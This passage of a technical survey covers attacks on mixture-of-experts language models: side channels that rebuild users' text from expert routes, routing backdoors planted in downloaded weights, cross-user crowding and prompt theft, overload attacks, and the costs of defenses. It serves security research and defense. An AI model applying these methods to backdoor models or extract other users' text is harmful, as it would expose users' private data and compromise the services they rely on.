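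The attack recovered 93.6% of the tokens in the model's answers from exact routes, 92.8% through the CPU channel and 82.5% through the GPU channel. These tests used the same kind of text as the attacker's training data. A classifier trained on medical answers recovered only 67.8% of the tokens in general ones, but training on all three datasets together raised this to 92.6%. Many mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "home" for "house". In one published example the year 1999 came out as 1989, which fits the paper's finding that the digits 1 and 2 take similar routes. An eavesdropper might therefore understand an answer but get its numbers wrong.

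Ding and colleagues also attacked DeepSeek-VL2, a model that processes images, using its exact routes. For 25.0% of photographs, they correctly identified which of 300 celebrities was shown, compared with 0.3% by guessing. They inferred facial attributes with an average accuracy of 85.3%, which is hard to judge without a baseline. Few of the people are bald, for example, so someone who always answered "not bald" would usually be right. Giving a second model the number of tokens per expert also helped it fill in the hidden part of a face more accurately.

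The measurements slowed the victim by only 1.2% to 7.9%, so the victim would be unlikely to notice. Other users made the attack harder. With three other copies of the model running, the share of experts that the attacker identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU.

These experiments all ran on one laboratory machine with a 12-core processor and a single GPU. Ding and colleagues left models spread over many GPUs to future work. A large service would also process several users' prompts in one batch, so the number of tokens per expert would be a total across all of them. A provider that doesn't let strangers run programs on its model servers blocks these channels altogether.

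*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) showed that timing alone can reveal information about a model's hidden instructions on a shared data-centre GPU, though the measurements slowed the victim about three- to fivefold. The attack relied on software that runs each expert separately, whereas vLLM's combined routines followed the same pattern at every step of generating an answer. *GATEBLEED* (2025) used the timing of a CPU's matrix unit to identify, with 100% accuracy, which of two experts had run, but one expert was much larger than the other. The signal weakened as their sizes converged, and Mixtral's experts are all the same size.

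### Rebuilding text from expert selections

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested how much text an attacker could recover from a perfect record of the routes in gpt-oss-20b, which picks four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They gave the attacker the list of chosen experts for every token directly, instead of through a side channel, and left out the router's scores.

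A rough count shows why the choice of experts might be enough to identify a token. Picking out one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to log₂ 35,960 = 15.1 bits, and 24 layers can carry up to 363. Nuriyev and Kulp's estimate from real text lowers that limit to 206 bits, because some choices are more common than others. The true figure is lower still, because layers repeat much of each other's information.

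Two decoders were trained on web text to identify tokens from their routes. The first used each token's route separately and identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. The second, a transformer trained on 100 million tokens, used the routes of 32 tokens together and identified 91.2% correctly, or about 29 of the 32. It did better because neighbouring tokens can make clear which token an ambiguous route belongs to.

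This decoding result assumes that the attacker already has complete routes from all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test longer passages, missing layers or a decoder trained on a different model. When they replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, accuracy fell but the decoder still recovered some text. Nobody has yet combined their decoder with the imperfect routes that *MoEcho* measured. The decoder might recover more than the simpler classifier that Ding and colleagues used, since it can use context to correct errors.

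An attacker may not need a side channel to get the routes. If volunteers or several companies run parts of a model on their own machines, each can record the routes that pass through. Operators may also keep routing logs to monitor the load. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, found that such logs can expose training data too. Their attacker tries to tell whether a text was among the private examples used to fine-tune a model. With OLMoE and scientific papers, an attack based on the model's output probabilities recognized 86.9% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. Adding the routing logs raised this to 95.3%. Across nine combinations of model and text, the gain was 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Freezing the router during fine-tuning did not help, because the vectors that reach it still change.

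The same problem can arise without a router. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed text almost completely from software that skips inactive neurons, even when it ran inside a virtual machine designed to hide its contents from the host.

### What it costs to hide the route

The easiest defense is to protect routing logs as carefully as the text itself, as Nuriyev and Kulp recommend. Adding noise to the logs is less attractive because Tan and colleagues found that it reduced the leak only as the logs became less accurate.

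Hiding the routes from someone who can observe the hardware or the network takes extra work. Ding and colleagues suggest running the experts in random order, evening out their computation and restricting access to performance counters, but did not measure the overhead. Padding is one way to even out the computation, and *CipherGenome* (2026), a study of private computation on DNA sequences, measured its overhead. Without padding, a classifier given the number of tokens each expert received had 54.9% accuracy in identifying which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A form of padding that revealed only one number per layer cut the accuracy to 8.9% and required 1.38 times as many places for tokens as no padding. Full padding removed the leak but required 2.71 times as many. The overhead for a chatbot could be quite different.

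If the attacker can see only the network, the operator can send every token to every processor, so that the traffic no longer depends on the routing. *INC-MoE* (2026) proposes this for speed rather than privacy. With 64 experts on four processors and eight experts per token, a processor holds none of a given token's experts 8.5% of the time, so the method sends only 9% more data than sending each token just where it is needed. In a larger system, with 256 experts on 32 processors, the same formula gives more than four times as much data as sending tokens just where they are needed. The method also leaves each processor's activity visible, so it would not stop an attacker who shares the machine.

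Encryption can hide both the text and the route from the company that runs the model. *SecMoE* (2026) encrypts the choice of experts, and *CryptoMoE* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) hides it by balancing the experts' loads. On three models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, *CryptoMoE* was 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as a dense baseline, with little loss of accuracy. Encrypted models can therefore keep some of the speedup from using few experts, but the comparison doesn't measure how much slower they are than an unencrypted service.

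## What deployed models and serving software do, and which attacks that permits

Attacks that let one user affect another through the router work only if the model limits expert capacity or lets experts choose their own tokens. Technical reports and source code show that large open models normally do neither at inference. Their designs do little to stop the other attacks, which require only a tampered download, a well-chosen prompt or access to the machine running the model.

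### Routers in recent open models

The best-known open models all use top-k routing, but the newer ones have far more experts than the models in the early attacks. *RepetitionCurse*, Li's survey and the developers' own reports give these figures for each MoE layer:

- Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 experts.
- Llama-4-Scout uses 1 of 16.
- gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128.
- Qwen3-235B uses 8 of 128 and has no shared expert.
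- DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256, plus one shared expert.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 6 of 384, plus one shared expert.
- Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, plus two shared experts.

Smaller developers are also increasing the number of experts per layer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters and 320 routed experts per layer, up from 128 in the previous version.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to its model card, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model faster, reports that the router converts each expert's raw score to a number between 0 and 1, adds a bias specific to that expert, and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals. The bias affects only which experts are picked. If one expert scores 0.60 with no bias and another scores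 0.55 with a bias of 0.10, the second gets the last available place because its total is 0.65, but the layer calculates its weight from the 0.55.

Someone who can edit the model could also attack these biases. Each layer has only 896 of them, and raising a few would send every token to the same experts. Such an edit would also affect ordinary text, so users would probably notice it sooner than a backdoor with a trigger.

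DeepSeek is the most explicit about token dropping. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that no tokens are dropped in training or in use, and *DeepSeek-V4* keeps V3's settings unless it mentions a change. Mixtral's standard implementation has no capacity limit, so it doesn't drop tokens either. Kimi's launch announcement for K3 (2026) describes training with fully balanced experts and fixed-size arrays, but doesn't mention whether any tokens were dropped during training.

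What DeepSeek and Mistral AI released does not fit the belief Hayes and colleagues held in 2024 that many deployed models used capacity limits with the vanilla dispatch order. Some services may have done so at the time.

### Capacity limits in serving and training software

What happens to a customer's tokens depends on the program that runs the model. One such program, vLLM, lists Meta, LinkedIn, Red Hat, Mistral and Hugging Face among its production users. In the documented code for vLLM's *fused moe* module, the function that assigns tokens to experts has no capacity setting. The module reserves memory for the number of tokens multiplied by the number of experts chosen per token.

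The software uses one row for each assignment of a token to an expert, so 96 tokens with two choices each need 192 rows. No rows are reserved for particular experts, so an expert that receives all 96 tokens takes 96 rows. The software then pads each expert's share to a whole number of blocks, much as *MegaBlocks* does, and one token never displaces another.

This is only one of vLLM's back ends. vLLM has two others for K3, according to its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), including MegaMoE, which DeepSeek released with V4. *RepetitionCurse* offers some independent evidence about vLLM as a whole. In its overload experiments on 13 models served with vLLM, repetitive prompts caused delays that a tight capacity limit would have prevented.

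The evidence for SGLang, another popular serving program, is less direct. *RepetitionCurse* groups it with vLLM and attributes the overload to a general lack of balancing constraints when models run. Operators who rely on SGLang being dropless should check their version.

Capacity limits remain mainly in training software. The *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration* page for Google's MaxText lists four modes that never drop tokens and a fifth that drops them if the developer sets a positive capacity factor, commonly 1.0 to 1.25. AMD's *Dropless MoE Training in JAX with Primus-Turbo* calls the dropping mode a common default in MaxText. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package* says that Megatron-Core drops no tokens by default.

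A company could accidentally serve a model with a capacity limit if it trained the model with token dropping and reused the same configuration. A capacity factor of 1.25 is tighter than the 1.6 at which the crowding-out attack worked, assuming both are defined the same way. But one user's tokens could displace another's only if the software counted all users' tokens together. If it applied a separate limit to each text, a user's late tokens might still be dropped, but only because of earlier tokens in the same text.

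A company might also add a limit on purpose, since He and colleagues showed that it can make a model much faster.

### Batches and stored prompts

Modern serving programs replace each finished request with a waiting one, so the other requests in an attacker's batch keep changing. *RepetitionCurse* also describes how vLLM and SGLang can process prompts on one set of hardware and generate answers on another. During generation, each request adds one token per step to the batch, so an attacker would need at least 38 requests in the same batch at once to fill an expert that has 38 places.

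Prompt caching is another obstacle. Services store the intermediate results of prompts and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. DeepSeek stores these results on disk for V4, and Kimi reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding work on its own service. Tokens with stored results do not pass through the router again. The tie-breaking attack needs the victim's prompt to pass through the router on every query, so if the service stored the prompt the first time, the attacker would learn little even if the victim kept sending it.

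Prefix caching, which reuses stored results when a new request has the same opening as an earlier one, does not stop the overload attack, because an attacker can change the first token of a repetitive prompt so that it no longer matches. On a service with a shared capacity limit, caching could also prolong the damage from crowding. If a victim's tokens missed an expert because it was full, the service would store the degraded results and reuse them for later requests with the same opening.

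### Expert choice with one token at a time

Expert-choice routing, which the tie-breaking attack requires, is a poor fit for models that generate one token at a time. If K3 used it with the same average of 16 experts per token, each of its 896 experts would take 1/56 of the tokens in the batch.

With 64 users each waiting for their next token, each expert would get 1.14 tokens on average, and which experts a user got would depend on who else was online. With a single user, each expert would get 0.018 tokens. Rounding this down to zero leaves the user's token with no experts, and rounding it up to one makes all 896 experts process that token, which defeats the purpose of an MoE model.

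None of the seven models listed above uses expert-choice routing, and no widely used language model appears to run with it.

K3's released code contains torch.topk, the routine whose handling of ties made the prompt-stealing attack possible. According to a proposed edit to that code, Hugging Face's *Optimize MoE routing counts with torch.bincount*, K3 uses the routine to rank the experts for one token. In the attack, the routine ranked different users' tokens for one expert. A tie in K3 therefore reveals nothing about anyone else's text.

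### Rounding differences and full experts

A dropless model can still give slightly different results in different batches, because the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

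Serving software often changes the order in which it adds numbers depending on the size of the batch. When there is little work, it splits a long sum into parts to keep the whole processor busy, then adds up the partial results. DeepSeek designed V4's software to be batch-invariant, meaning a token's output is bit-for-bit identical wherever the token is in a batch. This required replacing NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication and giving up split sums in most cases. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two programs, one for full loads and one for the remainder, and made both add in the same order. It describes the overhead when generating answers as negligible.

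Batch invariance and dropless routing solve different problems. Even with perfect arithmetic, a layer with a shared capacity limit would not be batch-invariant, because an expert drops tokens once it is full.

A service with batch-invariant software could detect crowding much more easily. Hayes and colleagues suggest running sensitive requests twice, with the batch in a different order each time, and investigating if the outputs differ significantly. Rounding can also make the outputs differ on ordinary software, so the operator has to decide how much of a difference to blame on it. Batch-invariant software removes that problem, so any difference would be a warning. Other companies that host DeepSeek's weights get this benefit only if they also use DeepSeek's software or an equivalent.

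### What closed developers do not publish

Kimi ranks K3 below two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published how many experts these models have, if any, or how their services handle an expert that is assigned too many tokens. Google has said that several of its Gemini models use MoE layers, but has not said what routing rule or expert capacity they use.

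Every developer has a reason to avoid capacity limits, because dropless models did better in published training comparisons. Google also has a reason to keep them, because fixed array sizes suit TPUs, although MaxText's dropless modes show that TPUs don't require them. An outsider can't easily find out whether a model uses limits by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the answers, because rounding also makes the answers vary.

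### How altered weights reach users

Most backdoors depend on where the victim gets the model, not on batches. DeepSeek publishes V4's weights on Hugging Face. K3's page there includes a one-line command that downloads and starts the model, and Dell lists K3 in a catalogue on the same site for customers who own its servers. In each case, the main evidence of the model's origin is the account name, unless the user compares checksums.

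Many people deliberately choose altered copies of models. *RepetitionCurse* collected the configurations of 139 MoE models on Hugging Face, each with more than 1,000 downloads. Over half had a Mixtral-like design with eight experts or fewer. The Mixtral models it tested included a Chinese version with a vocabulary of 57,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in the original, and a fine-tuned version from Nous Research. Both are legitimate, but an attacker who publishes a BadMoE checkpoint would present it the same way. BadMoE's largest test model also has the most common design in the collection, so the experiment is closer to what people download than a comparison with K3 suggests.

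People often compress large models to fit them onto smaller hardware. These copies pose the same problem, because their files cannot match the original's checksum. Moonshot gives people less reason to make such copies by releasing K3 with 4-bit weights.

Developers also build new models from their own older weights. Solar Open 2 began with selected weights from Solar Open 1. If Solar Open 1 had contained a backdoor, part of it might have carried over, but the studies of routing backdoors have not tested this kind of transfer.

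Routing code can also be distributed with the weights. The proposed edit to K3's code looks harmless, since it replaces the method of counting the tokens sent to each expert with a faster one that gives the same totals. But a similarly technical change to a model's own code could introduce a backdoor like *Capacity Overflow*, which needs the victim to run the attacker's rule for allocating places. An operator who loads the weights into vLLM's implementation would avoid such a backdoor.

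Most known malicious uploads to Hugging Face are files that run harmful code on the machine that opens them. Scans for such code do not detect backdoors trained into a model's weights. None of the studies discussed here found a routing backdoor that someone outside the study had planted in a public model, so it is unknown how common such backdoors are.

### The size of the models attacked

Most of the attacks have been tried only on models much smaller than current ones. The largest model that BadMoE backdoored is Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 34 times that size, and K3 is 60 times. The largest models in three other poisoning studies are smaller than Mixtral: about 16 billion parameters in BadSwitch, 14.7 billion in the later version of BadPatches, which attacked Google's V-MoE, and 10 billion in MoEvil.

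Planting a backdoor in a larger model takes more hardware. BadMoE's trigger search fitted on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. K3's weights take at least 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, so holding them would take 18 such cards, and training would need more memory. A hobbyist could not afford this, but a well-funded group could. Training only the routers, which hold about 590 million weights, or 0.02% of the model, would not help much, because the attacker would still have to run the rest of the model to see the effect of each change.

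The cross-user attacks are further from practice, since the crowding-out experiment used a modified Mixtral and the prompt-stealing experiment used two of Mixtral's 32 blocks. Researchers have tested attacks through the prompt on the models closest in size to current ones. They tried text meant to steer the router on a public service running DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), but it achieved little unless combined with an existing attack. They have measured overload in the laboratory on models of up to about 120 billion parameters.

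### What each attack requires

The table lists the control each attack needs. "Yes" in the last column means that an attacker can realistically get that control, not that the attack would succeed. "Only if misconfigured" means that the operator would have to make an unusual or careless choice.

| Attack | Weights | Serving settings | Batch | Prompt | Does current practice supply this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
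| Crowding out another user's tokens | None | A capacity limit shared by users | The other texts and their order | Attacker's own texts | Only if misconfigured, and even then without control of the batch; unknown for closed models |
| Stealing a prompt through ties | Read a copy | Expert-choice routing, with ties broken by position | Contents and order, with the victim's text repeated | Attacker's own texts | No |
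| BadSwitch | Train the model | A different routing rule for triggered inputs | None | Trigger | No for downloaded models; yes for a dishonest operator |
| BadMoE | Train a copy that the victim downloads | None | None | Trigger | Yes, where people use altered copies |
| BadPatches | Poison the training pictures | None | None | Trigger in a picture | Unknown, because it depends on the source of the data |
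| Capacity Overflow | Train a copy that the victim downloads | Capacity and dispatch order that change with load | A large batch with any contents | Trigger in a picture | Only if misconfigured |
| MoEvil | Supply one expert | None | None | None | Yes for assembled models; no for models trained as a whole |
| Slowing a service with a trigger | Retrain the router | Expert parallelism | None | Trigger | Yes, where people use altered copies |
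| Overriding routes in an open model | Read a copy | Full control of the attacker's own copy | None | Harmful request | Yes |
| Steering routes with added text | Read a related open model | None | None | Added text | Yes, if a close relative is open |
| Overloading processors with repeated text | None | Expert parallelism | None | Repeated token | Yes |
| Reading routes from hardware traces | Read a copy | A program on the victim's machine | Few other users | None | Only if misconfigured |

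### What dropless routing removes and what it leaves

Dropless top-k routing stops the crowding-out attack, prompt theft through ties, and *Capacity Overflow*, because all three require tokens to compete for places in an expert.

Dropless routing does not affect BadMoE, because its trigger and retrained experts act on the same text and the attack does not depend on interference between users' tokens. Steering text and MoEvil also still work, because both change which experts score highest, and a dropless router sends each token to those experts.

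The lack of a limit helps the overload attack, and K3's recommended layout gives an idea of the scale. Kimi advises running the model on 64 or more processors, and with 64, each holds 14 of a layer's 896 experts. If a repeated token sent all the work in a layer to the same 16 experts, the busiest processor would have at least 4 times its even share. If the experts were placed at random, the busiest processor would most likely hold two of the 16, which would make the factor 8. In the worst case, one processor would hold 14 of them, and the formula in *RepetitionCurse* gives a factor of 56. The total delay would grow by less than these factors.

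An attacker who retrained the router could aim for the worst case, which an ordinary customer could not do. vLLM and SGLang place experts on processors in numerical order unless the operator turns on load balancing, so if the attacker routes triggered tokens to experts with neighbouring numbers, most of those experts will probably share a processor.

DeepSeek trains V4 with a small penalty for uneven routing within a single text. Repeated tokens cause this kind of unevenness, so the penalty may help a little, but *RepetitionCurse* tested only one DeepSeek model, the much smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

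V4's first three MoE layers use hash routing, so an attacker could search the vocabulary for many different tokens whose experts are likely to share a processor, then use them to write a varied prompt that a filter for repetition would miss. The delay would probably be small, because only three of V4-Pro's 61 layers are affected.

Those layers could matter more for privacy. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to choose 6 experts from 384, and V4's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, so if the function spreads tokens widely, nearly every token has its own combination of experts. Someone who saw which experts a token used in one of these layers could then look the token up in a list, without the trained decoder that Nuriyev and Kulp needed for gpt-oss-20b. They would still need a way to see the route, such as a routing log or a program on the same machine.
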